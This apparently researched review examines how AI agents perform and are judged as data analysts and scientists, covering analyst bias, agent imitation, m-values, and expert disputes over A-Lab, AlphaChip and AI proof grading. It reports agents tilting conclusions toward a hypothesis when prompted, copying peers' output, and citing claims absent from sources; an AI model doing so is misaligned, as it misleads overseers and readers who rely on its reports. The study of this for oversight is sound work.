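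The instructions probably mattered more. Miao and colleagues' agents were given the line "Recall your perspective on this research question" at the start of each round, and were encouraged to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents the belief only once. Those agents also had to write a plan before running any analysis, follow it and avoid tuning the results, and they knew that an earlier study had found no general effect.

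The two studies also differed in what agents had to report. In Miao and colleagues' study, an agent reported one model out of 100. In the other, agents reported all the models they ran, about 53 per run for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, and the researchers averaged them. This gave agents less opportunity to favour one result.

The best evidence for this explanation is that Miao and colleagues' opposing agents also agreed in the first round, before they had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents were in a similar position throughout, because they had to plan before they saw results. However, reporting a single main result isn't enough to produce the bias, because Bertran and colleagues' agents also did that and a stated belief affected them only modestly. The bias may require repeated reminders of the belief, a long search guided by results, and a free choice of what to report.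 Nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

Evidence on whether human analysts' prior beliefs affect their results is also mixed. The red-card and immigration studies both originally found little connection, but Borjas and Breznau later reanalyzed the immigration study and found a gap between teams with different beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the 24 teams most opposed to immigration with 24 neutral ones. The opposed teams' estimates were slightly more negative on average, but two teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

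### An instruction to find support

Alizadeh and colleagues also directly instructed the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share of significant negative effects rose from 19 to 26 per cent, which chance could explain. But the number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from three to five.

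Claude Code did roughly what the prompt requested, so this is not evidence that it would distort conclusions without being asked. But a reader who sees the conclusion without the prompt could be misled. An overseer who looked only at the spread of estimates would also have missed the change, because it happened when the agent drew a conclusion from its estimates.

The researchers attribute the change to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under ordinary instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included an explicit rule, and none of those 11 runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis. Under the instruction to find support, eight of 20 plans included one. Of those 20 runs, 18 concluded in favour and only 12 had no rule, so at least six runs with a rule must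 have concluded in favour, and missing rules can't be the whole explanation. A few agents chose lenient rules or added one after seeing the results, so an overseer who asks for a rule also needs to check how strict it is and when the agent wrote it.

### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao tested whether agents would settle on the best method if they could criticise one another's work. They repeated the design of the finance study with 150 Claude agents. The agents used ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that follows the US stock market, to estimate yearly trends in six quantities, including trading volume and volatility. The experiment cost $1,558.

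At first the agents disagreed widely. On trading volume, they read the word "volume" in two ways. Those that counted dollars traded found a rise of about 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6 per cent. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both trends can be real, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if share prices go up.

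Two AI reviewers then rated and criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. As many as 42 per cent of the agents changed what they measured, but Gao and Xiao found that the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, changed by less than 11 per cent for every hypothesis. Agents were no more likely to move their estimates towards the median than away from it.

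In the last stage, each agent read the five top-rated reports and revised its work again. Among agents that used the same kind of measure, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 per cent on the hypotheses where they converged. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this to imitation. On market efficiency, many agents adopted the measure that the top reports used, which would be sensible if it was a better one. On volume, however, 87 per cent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. They gave no analytical reason for the change.

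Agreement among agents that have read one another's reports is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Even agents that are supposed to work alone may copy. In trial runs, before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents, some found other agents' output and used it.

### Methods that only people used

A large number of agents can also miss a whole approach. In the human finance study, 58 per cent of teams estimated trends from relative changes, but all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents instead fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, the most common kind of regression. This may be partly because the agents were told to estimate an average change per year and test whether it differed from zero, which suggests a trend line.

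Alizadeh and colleagues found the same kind of gap on immigration. They compared the agents' work with a catalogue of 174 analytical choices and found 32 that human teams had made but neither agent had. For example, human teams had included Hungary, Latvia, Slovenia, Poland, Croatia and Russia, and used factor analysis to combine several survey answers into one measure of attitudes. The prompt may again explain some of this, because it told the agents to focus on advanced welfare states.

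The agents differed from people in more ways than being less varied. Claude Code ran about three times as many models per run as the human teams did. It also routinely entered the stock and flow of immigrants in the same model, which none of the 342 models from the sampled human teams did. But the two agents' models resembled each other more than either agent's resembled the human ones, even though different companies built the agents.

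Using several companies' models still helps. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus chose another. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares. An overseer using only Codex would have seen near-unanimous agreement on a choice that determines whether measured volume rose or fell.

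### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses would have given. A p-value is calculated for one fixed analysis and describes how results would vary from sample to sample. The m-value, short for "multiverse value", keeps the data fixed and describes how results vary from analysis to analysis:

m(t₀) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

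Here t₀ is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set of analyses that passed review. The formula doubles the smaller of the two tail probabilities, as is usual for a two-sided p-value. If researchers reported analyses drawn at random from the reference set, 5 per cent of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

Suppose the AI agent in the dementia example reports a 12 per cent lower risk, and other agents produce 40 defensible analyses of the same health records. Two find a reduction of 12 per cent or more, and 38 find a smaller one or none. The smaller tail is 2/40, or 0.05, so m is 0.10. A reviewer might then show that 20 of the 38 wrongly adjusted for something the drug itself changes, and the overseer would remove them. Alternatively, the agents might add 40 slight variations of one analysis that found a 3 per cent reduction.

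| Reference set | Analyses finding a reduction of 12 per cent or more | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| The original 40 analyses | 2 of 40 | 0.10 |
| After removing 20 faulty ones | 2 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After adding 40 slight variations to the original set | 2 of 80 | 0.05 |

The data and the reported analysis are the same in all three rows, so the m-value depends only on which analyses the overseer admits and how often each kind appears.

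Miao and colleagues applied the method to 897 specifications from 42 of Breznau's human teams, using a reference set of 4,392 specifications that had passed review, from agents given pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. The central 95 per cent of the reference set's results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

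Among the human specifications, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random reporting. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 per cent for humans and 17 per cent for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

It could also mean that people and agents work differently. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never produced, and a result that is extreme among Claude's analyses may not be extreme among those that social scientists would consider. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with Codex and got the same classification for 93 per cent of the human specifications at the 0.05 threshold. That makes a quirk of one company's model a less likely explanation, but Claude and Codex may share habits that people don't have. A reference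 set that included human analyses would be a better test.

The mixture of prompts is also somewhat arbitrary. Miao and colleagues used each of the three attitudes in 20 runs, and another mixture would have produced different m-values. The 4,392 specifications are not independent, since they came from only 60 runs in which each round built on the last. The researchers allowed for this in their uncertainty estimates by resampling whole runs, but resampling doesn't show that they chose the right mixture.

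A high m-value is also not evidence that a claim is true. In the immigration data, a report that gave exactly the median estimate would have an m-value of about 1, even though 29 per cent of the specifications did not show a negative effect. An overseer also needs to see the share of analyses that agree on the direction. And if every analysis in the reference set shares an error, a result with that error will look typical and a correct one may look extreme.

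### Listing the choices before seeing the results

Gao and Xiao's alternative, agentic multiverse analysis, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how often agents choose a method. One agent lists the choices that a published paper's authors could have made. A second agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and specifies the significance test before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs combinations of the valid options, and a fourth checks the code. The result is the share of those combinations in which the estimate has the same direction as the published one and remains statistically significant.

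They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and reproduced the original estimates in all ten. The share of specifications that supported the published conclusion ranged from zero to 78 per cent. In one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30 per cent were significant and the typical effect was about half the published size. Five of the papers explicitly made a claim about robustness that their own data did not support.

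A high share of supporting specifications can still mislead. In another paper, 47 per cent of specifications supported the conclusion. But 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" on outcomes measured before the supposed cause occurred, so they shared an error.

With this method, the dispute about standards becomes a dispute about how the agent grades the options. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat the whole process. The two models agreed on the validity of 66 per cent of the options that both had listed, and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. One of the four papers on which they disagreed reported a randomised experiment. The first model required a test that repeatedly redraws the random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications passed it. The second model selected a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulating new data from the existing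 results, and 38 per cent of specifications supported the conclusion.

A third model checked four of the papers and twice declined to approve any significance test as the basis for a verdict. The three models agreed on questions that textbooks settle, but disagreed when statisticians can defend more than one test.

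## How have experts judged research produced by AI?

Experts in several fields have evaluated complete pieces of research produced by AI, including robot-made crystals, chip layouts and proofs of unpublished theorems. They often agreed about what a system had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a discovery, a successful replication or a solution.

### A-Lab's 41 new materials

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, mixes powders, heats them and measures the products with X-rays. Software then checks whether the intended compound has formed and, if it hasn't, picks another recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. They took the targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted compounds, and chose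 ones that did not appear in the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals.

A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks can be used to identify the material. To identify a product by Rietveld refinement, chemists calculate the pattern that a model crystal would produce, then adjust the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. At A-Lab, an AI agent made these adjustments. According to the supplement to the paper, now retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the agent was rewarded for reducing the mismatch and had trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound. A synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product by weight.

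Chemists at Princeton and University College London examined the published patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They mainly objected that A-Lab had looked for evidence of its target without ruling out known compounds that the same ingredients could form.

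Many of the known compounds were disordered versions of the targets. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so the ordered version of a well-known disordered material can look like a new prediction. Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 syntheses that A-Lab had classed as full successes and found four kinds of error, often more than one in the same compound:

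| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| A-Lab identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these errors.

One of the targets was an oxide of magnesium and nickel, Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues proposed that A-Lab had made an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which dissolve in each other in any proportion. The size of the repeating unit in such a mixture changes almost linearly with its composition. In ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), with x as nickel's share of the metal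 atoms, it is

a(x) = 4.214(1 − x) + 4.172x

A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which gives an x of about 0.26, close to the 0.25 that the target's formula requires. A-Lab had therefore made a material with the right composition, but chemists had already studied that material for decades.

X-rays could settle that case because the ordered and disordered crystals have different patterns, but they could not settle the case of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so its ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted A-Lab's data with a disordered compound known since the 1980s and preferred that explanation because it did not require a new compound. That is a sensible default, but it does not prove that A-Lab had made the known compound. They also had to trace the patterns from published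 graphs, which made their data imperfect, and they said that their fits were not definitive.

### What the correction settled

In *Author Correction*, which the journal published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had reanalysed the X-ray diffraction (XRD) patterns by hand and that A-Lab had reached the correct conclusion in 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were "inconclusive from XRD alone". They dropped one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. The success rate therefore fell from 71 per cent to 63 per cent, or 36 of 57 targets. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and removed "novel" from the original paper's title.

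The argument about novelty ended because the claim changed. The revised supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 38 of the 42 targets outside its list of failures, but under the new definition that no longer matters. The critics were right, however, that the original title misled anyone who read it in the usual sense.

The reanalysis also addressed part of the dispute about results. An identification can be correct even when the automatic fit is poor, and reviewers checked the new fits after publication. But reanalysing the same patterns by hand tests the software, not the technique. Leeman and colleagues had pointed out that several chemical societies require evidence of a new compound's composition as well as its structure, and that 50 per cent purity is an unusually low threshold for success. The correction acknowledged the first problem for four compounds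 and kept the purity threshold. Chemists who want evidence beyond a diffraction pattern have no reason to accept the other 36 compounds.

The same mistake has happened elsewhere. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI model that proposes new materials, predicted an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and chemists made a disordered form of it. Juelsholt reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new and was in MatterGen's training data. An overseer could catch such cases with little effort by asking for a search of known disordered compounds before synthesis.

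### Google's chip layouts

The A-Lab critics accepted that the robots had made something. In the dispute over Google's chip-placement system, later named AlphaChip, critics questioned whether the method worked as well as Google said. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in Nature in 2021 that an AI agent could arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. The agent placed one block at a time and received a reward at the end:

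R = −(W + λC + γD)

Here W is the estimated length of the wiring, C measures how congested the wires are, D measures how densely the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much C and D matter. Google first pre-trained the agent on other chip designs, then trained it on the new one.

In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method using Google's public code, after rebuilding parts that Google had not released. They compared it with human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Google's method usually did worse than at least one of these. Kahng then retracted the admiring commentary he had written for Nature when the original paper came out. Nature put a warning on the original paper while it investigated, but in 2024 it let the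 paper stand and published an addendum.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run Google's method. They said the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped before the agent had finished learning, and tested older kinds of chip. These are serious objections, because an agent that improves with practice will look worse if it gets less of it.

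The critics pointed out that Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time, and had said on its own code page that training from scratch gave results comparable to the published ones. As in cold fusion, people were trying to replicate a result without the full method. But pre-training was easier to check than palladium loading, because anyone could see whether a model had been pre-trained.

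Google released a pre-trained model in 2024. The San Diego group tested it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and reported that simulated annealing still generally did better. That weakens Google's explanation, although the test came from one side of the dispute. A more independent 2024 study by Zhihai Wang and colleagues compared other AI placement methods and found that measures such as estimated wire length often failed to predict the quality of the finished chip. If so, a better score on Google's reward formula would be weak evidence for either side. Google says it has used the layouts in several generations of its chips, which is better evidence of usefulness, but those designs are secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the alternatives.

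### Five of seven mathematicians

Expert judgements of AI-generated research can change even in mathematics, where people can check every step. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research questions that its contributors have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten questions in February and noted that human experts would have to assess the answers. The organisers did no formal grading in that round, so AI companies found their own experts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* initially described the company's proof for Problem 2 as probably correct, but withdrew that judgement after other mathematicians had looked at the proof.

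Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, offered solutions to six of the ten problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts accepted a solution to each of the six, unanimously except on Problem 8, where five of seven accepted it. The other two considered the proof incomplete because it was vague about how to extend a smoothing from the corners of a surface along its edges. Most of those who accepted it also found parts of it sketchy. The paper concluded that all seven agreed about the mathematics but had different interpretations of "publishable after minor revisions", the standard they had been asked to apply.

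The disagreement nearly went unnoticed, because three outside specialists had all accepted the proof before the deadline. Google consulted more people only after one of its own mathematicians had doubts. If two in seven qualified mathematicians would object to a proof, the chance that three chosen at random all accept it is (5/7)³, or about 36 per cent. Panels of two to four experts judged the other five problems, so their unanimous verdicts don't rule out similar disagreement.

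The number of problems counted as solved also depends on how the experts' verdicts are combined. Google counted Problem 8 as solved because a majority of experts accepted the solution. *RMA* (2026), which evaluates another mathematical agent on the same problems, counts a solution as correct only if every expert accepts it, and as inconclusive if they split. By that rule, Aletheia solved five problems instead of six, and Problem 8 is inconclusive.

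Other verdicts depended on conventions that the problems did not state. On Problem 5, one version of Aletheia used an older meaning of the technical term "slice filtration", so reviewers classed its answer as a misreading and did not check the mathematics further. Problem 7 concerned a family of symmetry groups that specialists assume, in that context, can be written as matrices. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that an AI checker unaware of this convention can report the assumption as a flaw. The researchers had to add the convention to the text before they could test whether their checker could find the real error in one of Aletheia's failed proofs.

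### What counts as a minor revision?

The organisers arranged the grading of the second round themselves. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the 39 solutions, without telling them which system had written each one. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass.

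Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The editors said that a proof with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was so sure a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix. They also ruled that a correct, comprehensible proof had to be rated "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations were.

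These rules affected the scores a great deal. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system, but 12 of the 17 solutions that passed needed minor revisions. If only flawless solutions had counted, the systems would have solved three problems between them. The table shows how many of each system's solutions would have passed under three different pass marks.

| System | Flawless only | Flawless or minor revisions (the rule used) | Major revisions also allowed |
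|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (nine solutions) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ProofCouncil led under the rule the organisers used, but it would have tied with ChatGPT under the strictest one. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of a technical fault. Momus came last under every rule.

A solution could pass even if a journal would have rejected it. Two solutions to Problem 2 borrowed the argument, and even the labels, of a published paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it. Both passed because the mathematics was right, though Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately. Passing them was reasonable for measuring whether AI can prove theorems, but the same standard would be a poor way to decide who deserves credit.

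Referees found some solutions hard to judge even with the definitions. One solution to Problem 8 relied on a claim that it attributed to earlier papers, but those papers did not contain it. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time trying to prove it, and debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The editors rejected it. Many other failures were clear to everyone. For Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, and the paper it cited did not contain that theorem.

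For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers replaced the four grades with a score from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. This penalises a system for making a referee read a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and that ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra seven. A system called Siege got three right and declined to answer five, on which it could have guessed without penalty under the old rules.

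### Training graders on the easy cases

Developers would like AI models to do this refereeing, and they need proofs with known grades to test them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from the second round. It drops one system's solutions because they contained so many errors, then keeps only the 16 remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the proofs for which an overseer would most want help, so a good score on the test is weak evidence of how a model would handle Problem 8.

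AI graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. Nvidia's Nemotron system entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and submitted proofs for all six problems. A panel of models had approved each proof, and a separate jury of models graded them later. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the jury also gave credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each of those proofs one point out of seven. The system still won a gold medal with 30 points, one above the cutoff. The jury had not seen the official marking scheme, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an overseer who relied on the jury as an independent check would have accepted two bad proofs.

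### A right answer with wrong reasons

Two experts graded the same AI research from a physics experiment at Stanford. For *HERA* (2026), Gomez, Bittner and colleagues built an AI agent that measures tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. They asked it how the atom-thin layers of carbon were stacked in two graphene devices. The agent reached the same conclusions as an expert who had already measured both devices and sealed his findings.

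The team then removed most of the laboratory's written guidance and repeated the test on the second device with two models. One model gave the wrong stacking order, and the other gave the right one, but two of its four lines of evidence were wrong. An overseer who compared only the final answer with the expert's would have missed those errors.

To grade the reasoning, the researchers used a language model to extract 151 claims from the agents' notebooks and records. They broke the claims into 561 separate statements and shuffled them so that the expert could not tell which run each came from. He marked every statement correct, partly correct or wrong. A second expert graded a subset containing 145 statements, and the two gave the same grade to 65 per cent of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

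κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score was 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was weighted so that a disagreement between "correct" and "wrong" counted four times as much as a disagreement of one step.

About 80 per cent of the disagreements between the two experts were by a single step, and most arose because the second expert was more lenient. Both experts ranked every run with the full guidance above the two runs without it. Graders with different thresholds can therefore still agree about which work is better, and an overseer who needs only a ranking may not have to settle on a threshold.

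Both experts had worked on the project, which is a reason to be careful with this result. The first had helped write the guidance, including its rules about what counts as evidence, so agents that followed it were likely to reason in ways he approved of. Experts from another laboratory might have disagreed more, and about different things.

### What reviewers miss without the code

The HERA graders had the agents' notebooks, but most reviewers see only a paper. Work on CodeScientist, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, suggests what they miss. The system designs experiments about AI agents, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. Peter Jansen and colleagues (2025) described 19 of its discoveries. Outside reviewers judged the write-ups as they would conference submissions and accepted 13. The researchers then inspected the code, reran experiments, and judged only six to be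 at least minimally sound and new.

The outside reviewers may have applied the same standard as the people who read the code, but they had only the write-ups to judge, so a larger panel reading the same write-ups would not have fixed the problem. The reviewers who read AI analysts' reports without seeing the 99 discarded models had the same problem. Nineteen discoveries in one field are too few to give a general error rate, but they do show that acceptance by a paper's readers is weak evidence about the code behind it.

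Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, makes some of this checking easier by linking each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4 per cent accurate. The average conceals a large difference between types of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
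|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines several findings | 57.9% |

Checkers can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but to judge an interpretation they have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and standards differ most on that. Another scientist might therefore have accepted some of the 42 per cent of interpretations that were marked inaccurate. The sample of interpretations was also small, though interpretations are usually the part of a report that readers care about.

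In *When AI Does Science* (2025), Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology by checking whether the genes it had picked did better than genes chosen at random. One gene, CDO1, clearly did: its activity before radiation had a correlation of 0.70 with how strongly breast cancer cells responded, and only about 0.4 per cent of random genes correlated as strongly. A second hypothesis, about DNA repair and the response of the p53 gene, failed because random sets of genes predicted the response just as well.

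The third case was harder to grade. Kosmos had proposed a set of 12 genes to predict which men's prostate cancer would return after treatment. The set put pairs of patients in the right order 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was statistically significant, but the size of the effect was not distinctive when compared with random sets of genes, and the researchers called the result plausible but uncertain. Someone who required only statistical significance would have counted it as a success. The comparison with random genes is a better standard here, because so many genes are related to cancer that a random set can often predict something.

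### When the answer key is wrong

All these studies use human judgment as the standard, but in TheoPhysEval some of the human solutions were wrong. Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that a human expert had worked out. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the researchers rechecked them and found that the errors were in the human solutions.

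The physicists agreed on what a correct calculation looks like, so they could settle these disagreements by pointing to the faulty step. It is less clear what would happen if a model's output contradicted the accepted interpretation of an experiment, since the experts might reasonably keep their own view.

Rechecking only the answers that differ from the key can raise a model's score but never lower it, and it misses any mistake that the model and the human both made. The researchers would have to recheck a random sample of the matching answers to estimate how common these shared errors are.

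### How often do reviewers of human papers disagree?

Some of this disagreement would exist without AI. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

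Each committee accepted about 26 per cent of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38 per cent. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.26/0.38, or roughly 0.3. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had been rerun.

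These figures are close to the 0.38 for the two HERA experts and the 0.30 for the statisticians who reviewed AI analysts' reports, though the three don't measure quite the same thing. Conference space is limited, so reviewers have to decide whether a paper is among the best quarter, and they weigh its interest and originality as well as its correctness. The HERA experts only had to say whether statements were true. They agreed no better on this narrower question, even within one project, which suggests that one expert's verdict of "correct" is less reliable than it sounds.

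High scores from human reviewers also don't reliably identify the papers that matter later. When Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence revisited their 2014 experiment in 2021, they found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were later cited. Citations are, however, only a crude measure of a paper's worth.

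## How can divided tests and verdicts be turned into one grade?

An overseer may need one grade for a claim when tests conflict or experts are split, just as a conference has to publish one list of accepted papers even if its committees disagree. Probability theory has exact rules for combining evidence, but each rule needs an input that the two sides may also dispute, such as how far to trust a test or whether two experts would make the same mistake.

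### A failed replication by a doubtful replicator

Suppose one laboratory reports an effect, and a second repeats the experiment and finds nothing. There may be no effect, or the second laboratory may have done the experiment badly. Assume that a competent laboratory gets a null result with probability 0.10 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it isn't, and that an incompetent one gets a null result with probability 0.90 either way.

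A believer gives the effect a probability of 0.80 and the replicator's competence a probability of 0.50, and treats the two as unrelated. That leaves four possibilities. For each one, she multiplies its probability by the chance of a null result:

| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of a null | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect real, replicator competent | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
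| Effect real, replicator incompetent | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| No effect, replicator competent | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| No effect, replicator incompetent | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.585, the overall chance of a null. By Bayes' rule, she divides the rows she is interested in by that total:

P(effect real | null) = (0.040 + 0.360) ÷ 0.585 ≈ 0.68

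P(replicator competent | null) = (0.040 + 0.095) ÷ 0.585 ≈ 0.23

Her belief in the effect falls by 12 percentage points and her trust in the replicator by 27, so the replicator's reputation suffers most.

A sceptic starts with a probability of 0.10 for the effect and 0.90 for the replicator's competence. In the same order, his products are 0.009, 0.009, 0.7695 and 0.081, which add up to 0.8685:

P(effect real | null) = (0.009 + 0.009) ÷ 0.8685 ≈ 0.02

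P(replicator competent | null) = (0.009 + 0.7695) ÷ 0.8685 ≈ 0.90

The sceptic learns almost nothing new about the replicator and becomes surer that there is no effect. Measured in odds, the two people disagree more after the null result than they did before. The believer's odds on the effect were 36 times the sceptic's before the experiment and are about 100 times the sceptic's afterwards.

Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The believer's resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists often treat as a flaw (Gershman, 2019), follows here from her low opinion of the replicator. If she had good grounds for that opinion, her conclusion is reasonable too. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* similarly concludes that experts on opposite sides of Weber's dispute can both be reasonable.

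### What an agreed calibration is worth

The believer and the sceptic could make progress by testing the replicator's competence separately. Suppose they agree on a known signal that a competent laboratory would detect with probability 0.95 and an incompetent one with probability 0.05. The replicator detects it. The believer's odds on competence were 1 to 1, and she multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, which gives odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 0.95.

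Now the same null result arrives. Her four products are

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.076

0.80 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.036

0.20 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.1805

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.009

and they add up to 0.3015. Her belief in the effect becomes (0.076 + 0.036) ÷ 0.3015, or about 0.37. The calibration gave her no information about the effect, yet it more than tripled the fall in her belief.

This works only if the believer accepts the calibration. Collins remarked that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept electrical pulses as a substitute for a gravitational wave. Suppose the believer thinks the known signal is easier to find than the real effect, so that even an incompetent laboratory would detect it half the time. Her odds that the laboratory is competent then rise only to 1.9 to 1, and the null result lowers her belief in the effect to about 0.62.

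Most psychology experiments can't be tested on a known signal. The nearest equivalent may be for experts to approve the design before anyone collects data, as they did for the ten disputed replications in Many Labs 5. *Many Labs 5*, by Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski, combined the original studies with all later attempts and found effects 78 per cent smaller, on average, than the original ones.

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that this Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem doesn't establish which hypothesis scientists ought to blame when an experiment contradicts a prediction. In her view, scientists often solve the problem by testing the other assumptions separately. She is right that Bayes' rule can't determine whether the believer's 0.50 was a sensible estimate of competence. But the arithmetic supports her remedy, because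 the separate test of the replicator made most of the difference. Uygun Tunc (2026) similarly argues that replications are informative when they test specific assumptions.

### When many replications fail

Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, use a simpler model for a series of failed replications. For each failure, they divide its probability if the effect is real by its probability if it isn't. This ratio is well below 1 for a careful replication and near 1 for a poor one. They then multiply a person's starting odds that the effect is real by all the ratios. In their example, an admirer of the original researcher starts at 50 to 1. Ten failures, with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, lower the odds to 0.54 to 1, a probability of about 0.35.

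A replicator can improve the ratio by departing from the original method. In a well-known experiment on whether hidden cues make people walk more slowly, students timed the participants with stopwatches. A later team used laser beams and did not find the effect. Earp and Trafimow argue that the better timing made the replication more valid, even though it was less like the original.

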